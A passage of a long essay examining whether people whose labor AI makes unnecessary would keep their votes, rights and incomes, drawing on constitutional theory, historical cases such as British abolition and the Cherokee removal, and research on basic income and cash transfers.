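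This assumes that nothing else changes, but AI would probably also change what owners want and how easily they can get it. Owners who don't hire anyone have no reason to hold wages down, just as mechanization gave planters less reason to control farm workers. But they would still want low taxes, and each percentage point of tax would cost them more in a larger automated economy. AI could also make persuasion, surveillance and force cheaper. Either change would result in owners getting their way more often, even if the constitution stayed the same.

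The theory doesn't predict how fast this would happen. It also doesn't explain why the vote would outlast the threat of revolt, although Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites extended the franchise assumes that it will. Levinson (2011) points out in *Parchment and Politics* that if the poor are too weak to protect a stream of payments, it is unclear how they could protect democracy itself. The account needs some other reason why the vote is harder to take away than money.

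### How a constitution can enforce itself

No higher police force can make a government obey its constitution the way the police can make an ordinary person obey the law. In *Law for States* (2009), Goldsmith and Levinson argue that constitutional law therefore shares this weakness with international law. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority.

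Courts can't ensure that laws hold when the power behind them fades, because they depend on other people to carry out their rulings. After the Federalist Party lost the election of 1800, it created new judgeships and filled them with its supporters. The new Congress abolished those judgeships in 1802 and soon began impeaching Federalist judges.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast argues that rulers respect limits when it is in their interest, which depends on citizens acting together. He presents a simple version with one ruler and two citizens in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005). Suppose farmers and merchants have 8 coins each, and a ruler tries to seize 3 from the farmers. Resisting costs a group 1 coin and succeeds only if both groups resist.

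| Who resists | Farmers' coins | Merchants' coins | Does the ruler succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Farmers only | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Merchants only | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Both | 7 | 7 | No |

The merchants save a coin by standing aside, so the ruler can rob one group at a time. They have a reason to help the farmers only if they expect the farmers to defend them in return. Both groups must also agree on what counts as an abuse, which is hard when their interests differ. A constitution helps by describing the acts that everyone should resist. If the ruler then expects united resistance, he leaves the farmers alone and nobody has to pay for a fight.

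Citizens who agree on what counts as an abuse know when to resist, but they need leverage to succeed. If the ruler had machines that could defeat both groups together, resisting would leave the farmers with 4 coins and the merchants with 7. Neither group would gain by resisting, however clearly the constitution defined an abuse.

A constitution could also survive after it stops serving a group that has lost its leverage. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists three conditions for a constitution to enforce itself. One is that it serves the "politically important groups", and this condition doesn't require it to serve anyone else.

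### Rules that the powerful enforce on one another

Some constitutional limits depend much less on ordinary citizens. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues that the people who restrained rulers in the past were often the administrators those rulers needed to carry out policy. Levinson describes several other reasons why powerful people follow rules they dislike. The table covers what would happen to each safeguard if ordinary citizens lost their leverage.

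| Why rulers keep to the rules | What this depends on | Without citizens' leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens would resist together | Their ability to defeat the ruler | It fails |
| Officials would refuse to help | The ruler's need for officials | It lasts until machines replace them, or longer if the machines also refuse unlawful orders |
| Parties expect to take turns in office | Real competition in elections | It can last if no party can make its victory permanent |
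| Politicians, lawyers and lobbyists have built careers around the rules | The cost of starting again under new ones | It can last while these people have influence |
| People can hardly imagine another system | Habit | It may fade slowly |

Powerful people would still need some rules even if they didn't need the public. Without an agreed way to choose a leader, they might fight one another, and owners need a way to settle who owns what. But those rules don't have to give everyone a vote. Venice largely restricted its Great Council to established families from 1297 and formally abolished its popular assembly in 1423. The republic lasted until Napoleon conquered it in 1797, which shows that a constitution can last for centuries while excluding most people.

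Elites who wanted to shrink the electorate today would first have to agree on new rules, and many politicians owe their jobs to the voters they would be removing. Levinson notes that people with the vote are unlikely to vote it away, but that someone could still take it from them by undemocratic means. Josh Chafetz, another legal scholar, replied that Levinson had overlooked that people may obey a constitution because they feel morally obliged to.

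None of these safeguards is very reliable in a new democracy. Weingast cites an estimate by Zachary Elkins and colleagues that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. Countries whose constitutions have lasted for centuries are exceptions, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical constitution would hold.

### Which written rights governments respect

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used case studies, survey experiments and statistics from many countries to test whether written rights change what governments do. Countries whose constitutions protected religious freedom, trade unions or political parties tended to respect those freedoms more. They found no similar pattern for rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech and freedom from torture.

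Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that churches, unions and parties can notice a violation, hire lawyers and bring people into the streets. Even these groups can usually only slow a government determined to repress them. The explanation fits Weingast's theory, because an organization solves part of the problem of acting together. It also suggests that some rights would hold up better than others if people's labor were no longer needed. Unions would lose members and the power to strike if their members' jobs disappeared, but churches and parties don't need their members to have jobs.

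Respect for existing rights might not be enough for people who had lost their wages. In *Personal Morality and Political Justice*, Levinson observes that American constitutional rights mostly forbid the state to do harm and seldom require it to help. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a second bill of rights, with rights to a job, a decent home and medical care, but the country never added these to its Constitution. Many other constitutions promise health care or education. Chilton and Versteeg found in a 2017 study that governments did not spend noticeably more on either after adopting such a promise.

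### Positions that outlived the power behind them

European monarchs kept their thrones after losing the power that had won them. Britain's king can still legally refuse to approve a law, but no British monarch has done so since 1708. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law legalizing abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and approved the law themselves, and parliament restored his powers within two days. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he would not approve a law allowing euthanasia, so parliament changed the constitution to make his approval unnecessary.

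These monarchs kept their titles, palaces and public funding but lost the power to block laws that elected politicians wanted. Citizens without leverage might be in a similar position. They could go on voting for generations, and even live well, as long as they never voted for anything that the owners of the machines strongly opposed. Many other monarchs fared worse. Nearly every European country had a monarch in 1914, and about half of those countries have since abolished the monarchy, including Russia, where revolutionaries shot the former tsar and his family.

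British aristocrats have kept much of their land despite losing political power. Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws in 1911 and removed most hereditary members in 1999. But the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. Inheritance taxes forced many families to sell their estates, but the state did not confiscate them outright.

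One reason is that the law that protects dukes' land also protects homeowners, banks and companies, who would all worry if the government started seizing land. Weak people may therefore be safer when the powerful rely on the same rights. A small shareholder in an AI company might benefit from the law that protects its largest owners, though those owners could still find ways to favor themselves. But aristocrats were never entirely weak, because their land brought them money and influence that a vote alone would not.

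Small states are legally equal to countries that could easily conquer them. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and no army, but its vote in the United Nations General Assembly counts as much as China's. Goldsmith and Levinson quote the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who argued that great powers could violate a small country's rights without fearing effective punishment. Yet conquest has eliminated hardly any internationally recognized states since 1945, though it eliminated many before then.

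Goldsmith and Levinson describe two explanations for why countries comply with international law. Realists think countries often obey a rule only because they don't want to break it. Few governments, for example, would gain much from conquering Tuvalu. Institutionalists think countries give up short-term gains because they benefit when others do the same, as when countries respect each other's borders. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Kuwait's oil gave the coalition another motive, so the case doesn't show that other countries would make the same effort for a state that had nothing they wanted.

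### Rights that failed when their holders were weak

In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee the land they had not given up. It wanted peace on its frontier, where Britain and Spain were also seeking Native allies. That competition largely ended after the War of 1812, and settlers wanted Cherokee land to grow cotton. In 1830 Congress authorized the removal of Native nations. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by a common estimate 4,000 died.

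Black southerners lost the vote even though the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying it because of race, remained in force. Federal troops stopped protecting the South's last Republican governments in 1877. White Democrats used violence and fraud to keep many Black men from voting, and from 1890 they rewrote state constitutions to impose literacy tests and poll taxes. In Louisiana, registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. When Black citizens of Alabama asked the Supreme Court in 1903 to order officials to register them, it replied that such an order would be "an empty form" unless the court itself supervised the voting.

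These cases support different parts of the argument. Black southerners lost the vote while planters still depended on their labor, so a loss of economic value can't have been the cause. They had lost the troops who protected them, and white violence made it dangerous to organize. The Cherokee case is closer to what people fear from AI, because settlers wanted Cherokee land and had little use for Cherokee labor.

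The delays suggest that rights can outlast the power behind them for a while. Thirteen years passed between the end of federal protection and Mississippi's new constitution, and about thirty before the last southern state followed. The Cherokee were forced west 23 years after the War of 1812 ended. Many people had lost their rights in practice long before the formal change, so the change in law was a late sign of the loss.

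Written rights were still useful later. The Fifteenth Amendment gave Congress authority to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled Native tribes in Washington State to up to half the fish that could be caught from certain waters without depleting the stock. The tribes were a small minority with little economic power, but they had a text that a judge could enforce. They also needed a federal government willing to carry out his ruling.

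### Whether the vote would still be real power

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay, argues that citizens without economic value would depend on goodwill. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest rather than his kindness. The essay imagines 10,000 people who own all the advanced AI and robots. They could trade with one another and ignore everyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone an income, but the essay argues that this would also rely on goodwill.

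One commenter objected that governments collect taxes by force, and that voters have formal control over the government. Factory owners also depend on formal rights, since they own their factories only because police and courts treat them as the owners. If formal rights collapsed whenever their holders lacked physical power, workers would have taken the factories long ago. The commenter doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labor receives 60% of income rather than nothing. The commenter also suggested that AI might strengthen the vote, because machines that reliably followed the law would make it harder for officials to ignore what voters had decided.

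The reply was that workers and owners face different risks. A worker who joins a revolution today could lose a fairly comfortable life and perhaps end up with something worse than capitalism. Owners with loyal machines could gradually weaken democracy through lobbying, at almost no risk. Institutions might continue for a while out of inertia, until powerful people discovered how much they could get away with. The commenter agreed that AI could make coups easier and that governments would need stronger formal checks.

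The disagreement depends largely on who could change the machines' instructions. If elected governments and independent courts controlled an automated army, a vote could give real power even to someone whose work was worth nothing. If a few executives or generals could secretly change the army's orders, voters would depend on their goodwill. In an intermediate case, voters might rely on many officials who watched one another. That is safer than relying on one person's goodwill, but it still leaves the decision to others.

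*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving citizens control over the machines. Each person would hold part of a cryptographic key, a secret code the AI would need before accepting an order. Thousands or millions of people acting together could stop the country from functioning, but no individual could. This would give citizens de facto power that didn't depend on their work. The scheme would fail if someone could remove the key requirement or build an equally powerful system without one. According to the essay, it is also unlikely to extend beyond a single country. Citizens would have to obtain their keys while they still had enough leverage to insist on them.

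## Moral progress for groups without leverage

Citizens who lost their leverage without obtaining such keys would depend on whether powerful people thought it wrong to mistreat them. Moral conviction has sometimes changed how the strong treat the weak. It is hard to tell how much conviction can achieve alone, because the strong often also have selfish reasons to make the same changes.

In 212, the emperor Caracalla made nearly all free men in the Roman Empire citizens. Some historians think he mainly wanted more taxpayers and soldiers. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call the change an improvement from a moral point of view, but they reserve the term "moral progress in the robust sense" for improvements that come about through people's moral reasoning and feeling.

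A clean test of whether moral commitment can replace leverage would need a group with almost no economic or political power, powerful people who make real sacrifices to help it, and help that outlasts changes of government and hard times. No case meets all these conditions perfectly. Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the most famous candidate because it seems to have cost so much.

### What Britain gave up

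Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free more than 800,000 people in the colonies. The navy hunted other countries' slave ships until the 1860s. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign against the trade killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years.

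| Source of the cost | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

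These rows add up to 1.95%. They match the published total only if the lost exports to West Africa are excluded, which Kaufmann and Pape may have done to avoid counting some goods twice.

The historian Alan Lester objects to campaigners who present the total as the cost of the navy's patrols. The patrols were part of the smallest item, and most of the total is income that Britain might have earned if it had kept trading in slaves and relying on their labor. Forgone profit is still relevant, since a country that cared only about money would not have given it up, but it is easier to give up future profits than to pay higher taxes. Taxpayers did pay £20 million in compensation, about 5% of a year's national output, and all of it went to slave owners.

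British patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarizes research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. Yet traders took about three million people across the Atlantic after 1807, almost a quarter of all those they ever shipped. Many of the freed Africans ended up in new forms of bondage, according to Richards's *Bonds of freedom* (2025). The trade fell most after Brazil banned it in 1850, while British warships were burning slave ships in Brazilian harbors.

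### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to build British industry, but that the sugar colonies were in decline by the time Parliament acted. Industrial Britain wanted free trade, and protecting colonial sugar had become a burden. On this view, abolitionists won because their cause now suited British capitalism.

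Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had attacked a thriving business. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, just as Parliament was banning the slave trade. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Most of the decline followed abolition, which supports Drescher.

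A weaker economic explanation is still plausible. In *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, Walvin and Radburn describe a growing revulsion against many kinds of cruelty, and a growing trade with India that made the Caribbean less important to the empire. The Caribbean's reduced importance may have made it easier for Britain to act on moral objections to slavery.

*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) found evidence that both financial interests and moral values influenced support for abolition. Members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely than others to take the antislavery side in 1833. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had a link to slave plantations, compared with 30% of the merchants. But the nobles were no keener on abolition than the merchants, even though only 7% of the nobles had such links. Industrialists talked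 more about harm and fairness than other members did, even in speeches on subjects other than slavery, and nobles talked about them less. Moral conviction seems to have had the most effect on people who would lose little by acting on it.

British shoppers' commitment to ending slavery had limits when it raised the prices they paid. From 1835 Britons paid over £5 million a year extra for sugar because high duties kept out cheaper, slave-grown imports. They put up with this until Parliament equalized the duties in 1846. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba then grew quickly. British shoppers were now helping to fund the slave trade that their navy was trying to stop, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year, close to their all-time peak.

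### Rebels and religious voters

Enslaved people had some leverage because they could revolt. In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) found that members of Parliament were more likely to back abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. He argues that revolts lowered the value of slaves, so owners became more willing to give them up for compensation. In a preliminary estimate, he credits the revolts with 37 to 43 votes among 192 constituencies.

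The link to revolts is more convincing than the explanation. The final bill passed its second reading unopposed, so Leon-Ablan used the contested votes that shaped its terms. Figueroa and Fouka describe the antislavery side in the 1833 votes as favoring low compensation, which owners hoping for a payout were unlikely to want.

The later campaign against foreign slave traders is a clearer example of moral progress for a group without leverage than emancipation is. Africans aboard a Brazilian ship could not vote in Britain or damage British property, so they depended on British supporters. The most committed supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but Dissenters were about 21% of the electorate after the 1832 reform.

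Elections were close enough for Dissenters to decide the result. If the governing party were set to beat its rival by 54% to 46%, and a fifth of the Dissenters (4.2% of all voters) switched sides, the rival would win by 50.2% to 49.8%. In 1841 the government fell after it proposed to let in cheaper foreign sugar and 33 of its own members deserted it. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt the cause of a moral minority because they need its support.

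Gwee and Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology best explained how members voted. Dissenters' votes at elections could still have been important, because principled voters can elect politicians who share their principles and frighten those who don't.

The Dissenters acted only partly out of sympathy for Africans. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocrats and bishops who oppressed them at home, and they feared that God would punish England. Most Britons had thought slavery wrong since the middle of the eighteenth century and had done nothing about it. Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change* stresses how wide this gap between holding a value and acting on it can be. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that no society would sacrifice so much purely for the sake of foreigners. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers came close in 1789, when they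 petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

### Children at work

Parliament also passed a factory law in 1833 that banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and provided for inspectors to check. Lord Ashley, an evangelical aristocrat, led the campaign in Parliament, and many mill owners opposed him. Landed gentlemen and manufacturers both found it easier to condemn businesses that weren't their own, which meant factories for the gentlemen and plantations for the manufacturers.

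Children could not vote, and both employers and parents gained from their work. But other adults could gain from a ban. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) argues that workers who compete with children support a ban unless their own children earn much of the family's income. Suppose a ban would raise an adult's yearly pay from £30 to £36. A father whose two children together earn £12 a year would lose £6 overall, while a father whose children were at school would gain £6. A country can therefore remain stuck with child labor because families have planned on their children's earnings.

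This makes foreign boycotts riskier than they look. Doepke and Zilibotti later argued that trade measures against child labor may delay a ban, because adults lose their reason to campaign for one if children move from export factories to work that adults don't want. Another reason children are a poor test of moral commitment is that employers will need them as workers, and governments will need them as taxpayers, when they grow up.

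### People with severe intellectual disabilities

Most people with severe intellectual disabilities never do paid work, few vote, and many need expensive lifelong care. For much of the twentieth century, governments treated them terribly. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization in *Buck v. Bell*, and American states eventually sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of whom had no disability. Germany under the Nazis murdered more than 200,000 disabled people. Nazi propagandists complained about the cost of keeping them and called them "useless eaters".

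Treatment then improved greatly without these people becoming any more useful to the economy. American parents formed a national organization in 1950. President Kennedy, whose sister Rosemary had an intellectual disability, signed laws in 1963 to fund research and services. In 1975 Congress guaranteed disabled children a free public education. Large state institutions held about 195,000 people with intellectual disabilities in 1967 and hold fewer than 20,000 today, because most people with these disabilities now live with their families or in small homes.

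Public support for people with severe disabilities is probably the best evidence against the claim that institutions serve people only because they need them. For half a century, taxpayers have paid for the care of people who could give them almost nothing in return and could not threaten them. But the parents of disabled people could vote, sue and lobby, and disability occurs in rich families as well as poor ones. The group is also small enough for a rich country to support easily. Even so, its funding isn't secure. In 2025 Congress cut planned federal spending on Medicaid, the health program that pays for most of this care, by roughly $900 billion over ten years.

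### Foreign aid and its sudden cuts

Foreigners can't vote in the countries that send them aid. From 1975 to 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their national product in aid that recipients could spend wherever they liked. Norway, the most generous donor, gave 0.81%. The average is about an eighth of Kaufmann and Pape's figure for the campaign against the slave trade.

Evangelical Christian voters also helped win support for PEPFAR, the HIV program that President George W. Bush launched in 2003. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives.

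In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid. By July his administration had closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and canceled more than four-fifths of its programs. Britain announced it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 and spend the money on defense. In early 2026 Congress approved about $50 billion for diplomacy and aid, roughly a sixth less than the year before, though more than Trump had requested.

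Foreign aid has lasted more than seventy years, so moral commitment can support modest help for a long time. But the people who lost their medicine in 2025 had no way to punish those who took it away. Their supporters in Congress saved part of the budget only after many clinics had closed.

### Farmed animals

Farmed animals can't bargain, revolt or vote, so every law that protects them depends on human concern. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012. Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. More than 40% of American laying hens now live outside cages, up from about 10% a decade ago.

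Over the same period, people have killed a growing number of animals for food. The number of land animals slaughtered each year rose from about 8 billion in 1961 to more than 80 billion in 2023, and most were chickens. The number per person roughly quadrupled. Fish farms kill roughly another 100 billion animals a year, though estimates vary widely.

Consumers will accept a rule that adds a little to the price of eggs, but few will give up meat. Sentience Institute, which studies how social movements succeed, compared the campaign against animal farming with British antislavery and concluded that activists need to focus on changing institutions. However, farmed animals are worse off than most unneeded groups would be, because people want their bodies. In this respect they are more like enslaved workers than people whom nobody needs.

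### Why moral concern spreads

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning pushes people to care about more and more others. People who have to defend their conduct need reasons others can accept, so they can't just say that their own interests matter more because they are theirs. The same reasoning applies to strangers and to any animal that can suffer. If Singer is right, people who are no longer needed should keep their protection, because they can suffer as much as before. The rise in animal slaughter suggests that people can hear this argument, and even accept it, for a long time without acting on it. May's *Moral Progress for Better Apes* also criticizes Singer for leaving the exact mechanism unclear.

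Buchanan and Powell think security matters more. In May's summary of their theory, people tend to include outsiders when they feel safe and exclude them when outsiders seem to bring disease or compete for resources. British history partly fits this. Parliament blocked abolition while it feared revolution in the 1790s, and passed it after victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had made Britain safer. On this theory, the owners of a rich automated economy might be generous, but an arms race or a fight over land could make them less generous.

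According to May, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think attitudes to gay people changed quickly because nearly every community discovered that some of its own members were gay, and people had to choose between their prejudice and someone they loved. This emphasis on personal ties fits the history of intellectual disability well. It implies that unneeded people would be safest if the powerful still had friends and relatives among them. But May notes that contact can also increase hostility, and argues that trust and respect matter more than living side by side.

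Karl Marx and many later writers have held that moral ideas follow interests. If so, once nobody profited from treating people well, the powerful would come to believe that those people deserved less. Nazi propaganda about disabled people shows how such beliefs might sound, but the improvements in their treatment since then are hard to explain this way. Figueroa and Fouka can account for such improvements because they argue that morals change when people with different values and little to lose gain power. Their argument is not very reassuring about AI, because the people gaining power would be those who owned the machines, and they would also have to pay for everyone else.

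### When most people need advocates

In nearly every case, the weak had advocates with leverage of their own. Dissenters could bring down a government, and parents of disabled children could sue a state. Moral commitment mattered a great deal, but often by directing power that somebody already had.

Helping a majority in this way may be harder, partly because it costs more. Suppose a country of 100 people has an average income of $50,000 and gives $25,000 a year to anyone who can't earn a living. Supporting one person takes 0.5% of the country's income, while supporting 90 takes 45%. If automation made the economy ten times as large, supporting those 90 at the same level would take only 4.5%, assuming prices did not rise. That is affordable, but more than twice the share that Kaufmann and Pape think Britain gave up.

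A majority would have some advantages that Africans on slave ships lacked. Its members could speak for themselves, they would share a country and often a language with the owners, and at first they would have most of the votes. But owners might well fear a majority that could vote to tax them heavily, whereas few people fear that disabled children will take their property. If Buchanan and Powell are right, that fear could make the owners less generous.

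Sympathetic people would also find it harder to act as the Dissenters did. A fifth of the electorate could force British governments to keep ships stationed off West Africa because those governments needed votes to stay in office. If governments no longer needed voters, even a much larger group could only appeal to the consciences of the people in charge.

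## Whether an unconditional income gives people leverage or makes them dependent

People who lived on the goodwill of the powerful could lose their support whenever the powerful changed their minds. One way to make that support more secure is to settle it in advance as an unconditional transfer, a regular payment without a test of work or need. A transfer that everyone receives is usually called a basic income. Its supporters say it would make people more independent because they could refuse bad jobs. But if AI did most of the work, a basic income might instead make people dependent on whoever paid it.

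### The power to refuse a job

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that free people need "the power to say no" to working for others. Someone with enough land to feed a family has this power. Most people own too little, so they have to accept some employer's terms. An income large enough to live on would let them refuse. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued that such an income would also help workers act together by serving as a strike fund that never ran out.

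In the earlier strike example, an extra $300 a week for each worker was enough to make the employer settle, and a basic income could provide that money. But this works only because production stops when the workers leave. If machines kept the factory running, the employer would lose nothing, no matter how long the workers could afford to stay out.

Similarly, one person who turns down a job will get a better offer only if the employer wants them enough to make one. A basic income can therefore increase people's bargaining power over employers only if someone wants their work. People whose work nobody wants would still be free to spend their time as they liked, which Widerquist values for its own sake.

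Even people whose work is in demand may not get better jobs this way. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked slightly less than a comparison group, but the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. The study is a weak test of Widerquist's idea, because the money was temporary and an employer could easily hire someone who wasn't receiving it. A payment to the whole workforce might have a larger effect.

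### When everyone depends on the same payer

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to make up for lost wages moves the problem instead of solving it. People would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend more on the state treating them well at a time when the state needed them less. Economic leverage would shift from citizens to the government.

Venezuela shows how a government can use this kind of leverage. In 2017 it introduced a "fatherland card", which people used to collect bonuses and subsidized food. During the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up booths near polling places where voters could have their cards scanned, and many expected a reward for doing so. The ballot was secret, but the booths gave poor people reason to fear that officials were keeping track of them.

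A payment that goes to everyone by a fixed rule is harder to abuse than one that officials hand out as they choose. The government would have to break or change the rule before it could cut off a protester's payment. But a uniform payment doesn't protect people from a cut that affects everyone, and a government that controls the payment system might be able to make exceptions quietly.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people with no other income might feel forced to become full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group more. For example, if ten equally large groups each received $20,000 per member a year, one group could gain $1,800 per member while everyone else lost only $200. Each group would therefore have a much stronger reason to lobby for itself than to resist any one rival's demands. The prospect of constant lobbying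 is one reason he fears that governments might restrict protest.

People might also have to compete with machines for the money. Duvenaud imagines a time when the resources that support one person could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that many people found more sympathetic. Spending those resources on "legacy" humans might then look irresponsible. This depends on people coming to care about such beings, and human voters would have an obvious reason not to, since their own income would be at stake.

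Retired people are evidence against the bleakest version of this argument, since living on government pensions hasn't stopped them from using their political power. But their incomes are safe partly because governments still answer to voters.

### What cash does to people's politics

If money gave people more political power, recipients might vote more or join more campaigns. Broockman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, using the same American experiment that Vivalt studied. Nonprofits gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income adults and $50 a month to 2,000 others for three years. The researchers used surveys, interviews and official voting records.

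The larger payments had no detectable effect on whether people voted or took part in politics. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the researchers could rule out an effect as large as that gap. Trust in government and support for democracy didn't change either. Some evidence suggested that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government help.

Recipients became more favorable toward their state's governor, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results. The governor had nothing to do with the money. Recipients may have been in a better mood and judged everyone more kindly, since their feelings toward their own and other racial groups also warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A ruler might therefore gain a little popularity from payments that someone else made.

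Money may affect children's political habits more than their parents'. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino and began sharing the profits equally among its members. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee et al., 2018) linked a long-running study of local children to voting records. The payments made children from initially poorer families more likely to vote as adults, but had no effect on whether parents voted. The three-year American experiment was too short to detect a change like this.

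The results are different when people know the government is paying. After an economic crisis, a new left-wing government in Uruguay ran an emergency program from 2005 to 2007 that reached nearly a tenth of households. It paid them about $70 a month, more than half the income applicants had reported. Officials calculated a score from each household's circumstances and accepted those below a cutoff, so families just above and just below it were otherwise similar.

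Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, found that households that received government transfers were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The effect continued after the payments ended. If people had praised the government only because they feared losing the money, the effect should have faded, although some may have hoped to benefit from the next program. In an earlier version, Manacorda and colleagues argued that voters had learned which party was likely to help people like them, but they could not rule out simple gratitude.

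In Uganda, a government program had the opposite effect. Groups of young people in the poor north applied for grants to train and set up in trades such as carpentry and tailoring. The government chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random and gave them an average of $382 per member, about a year's income. Four years later, recipients were earning 38% more than applicants who received nothing.

*Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) reports that grant recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and that they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition. In an earlier version of the paper, 88% of applicants who got no grant said they had voted to re-elect President Museveni in 2011, and the figure was 4 percentage points lower among recipients. The share who had joined or worked for the opposition rose from about 4% to 7%.

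The recipients changed how they acted politically without changing their opinions of the parties. One explanation is that people with their own income no longer needed favors from the ruling party, so they could oppose it openly. But the researchers had not planned to study politics when they designed the experiment, and working in groups may have made recipients more politically active.

The Ugandans' grant came all at once, so nobody could threaten to stop it, and many used it to buy tools that raised their earnings for years. Uruguayans received a monthly payment from a government they could credit for it. These differences may explain why the programs had opposite effects, but the countries also differ in many other ways. Uruguay had free elections, while Uganda's president, Museveni, had been in power since 1986 and relied heavily on patronage. People in all these studies could also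 earn money elsewhere, so none of the studies shows how people would behave if one payer provided everything they had.

### Why compensation has not calmed displaced workers

Governments in rich countries have long supported people who lose their jobs to machines, yet workers threatened by automation have often turned to right-wing populist parties, including in countries with generous welfare systems. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, suggests that government payments replace workers' pay but not the purpose, companionship and status that their jobs gave them.

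Jacobs surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in mid-2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. Of the people who valued their work mainly for its own sake, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for the money. The offers were hypothetical, so people may have overstated how attached they were to their jobs.

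The survey supports only part of the explanation. Workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than money were no more likely to favor populist parties. Those among them who expected AI to damage their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, but Jacobs can't tell which belief caused the other. Some evidence also suggests that compensation helps. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that American voters punished presidents less for jobs lost to foreign competition where more of the affected workers had qualified for government assistance.

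People who thought AI was likely to take their job said they would give it up for a smaller guaranteed income than other people would. They may have been more pessimistic in general, but bargaining could also explain this, since people who expect to lose their wages soon have less to give up. Workers who wait until AI can replace them may therefore settle for much less than they could have won earlier.

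### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth for more than four decades. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put part of Alaska's oil income into a permanent fund. Legislators first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court rejected that plan because it treated newcomers unfairly, so in 1982 everyone got the same amount, $1,000.

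The dividend then followed a formula based on the fund's earnings over the previous five years. It was so popular that when politicians asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of those earnings on government, more than four-fifths of voters said no. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so it was $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

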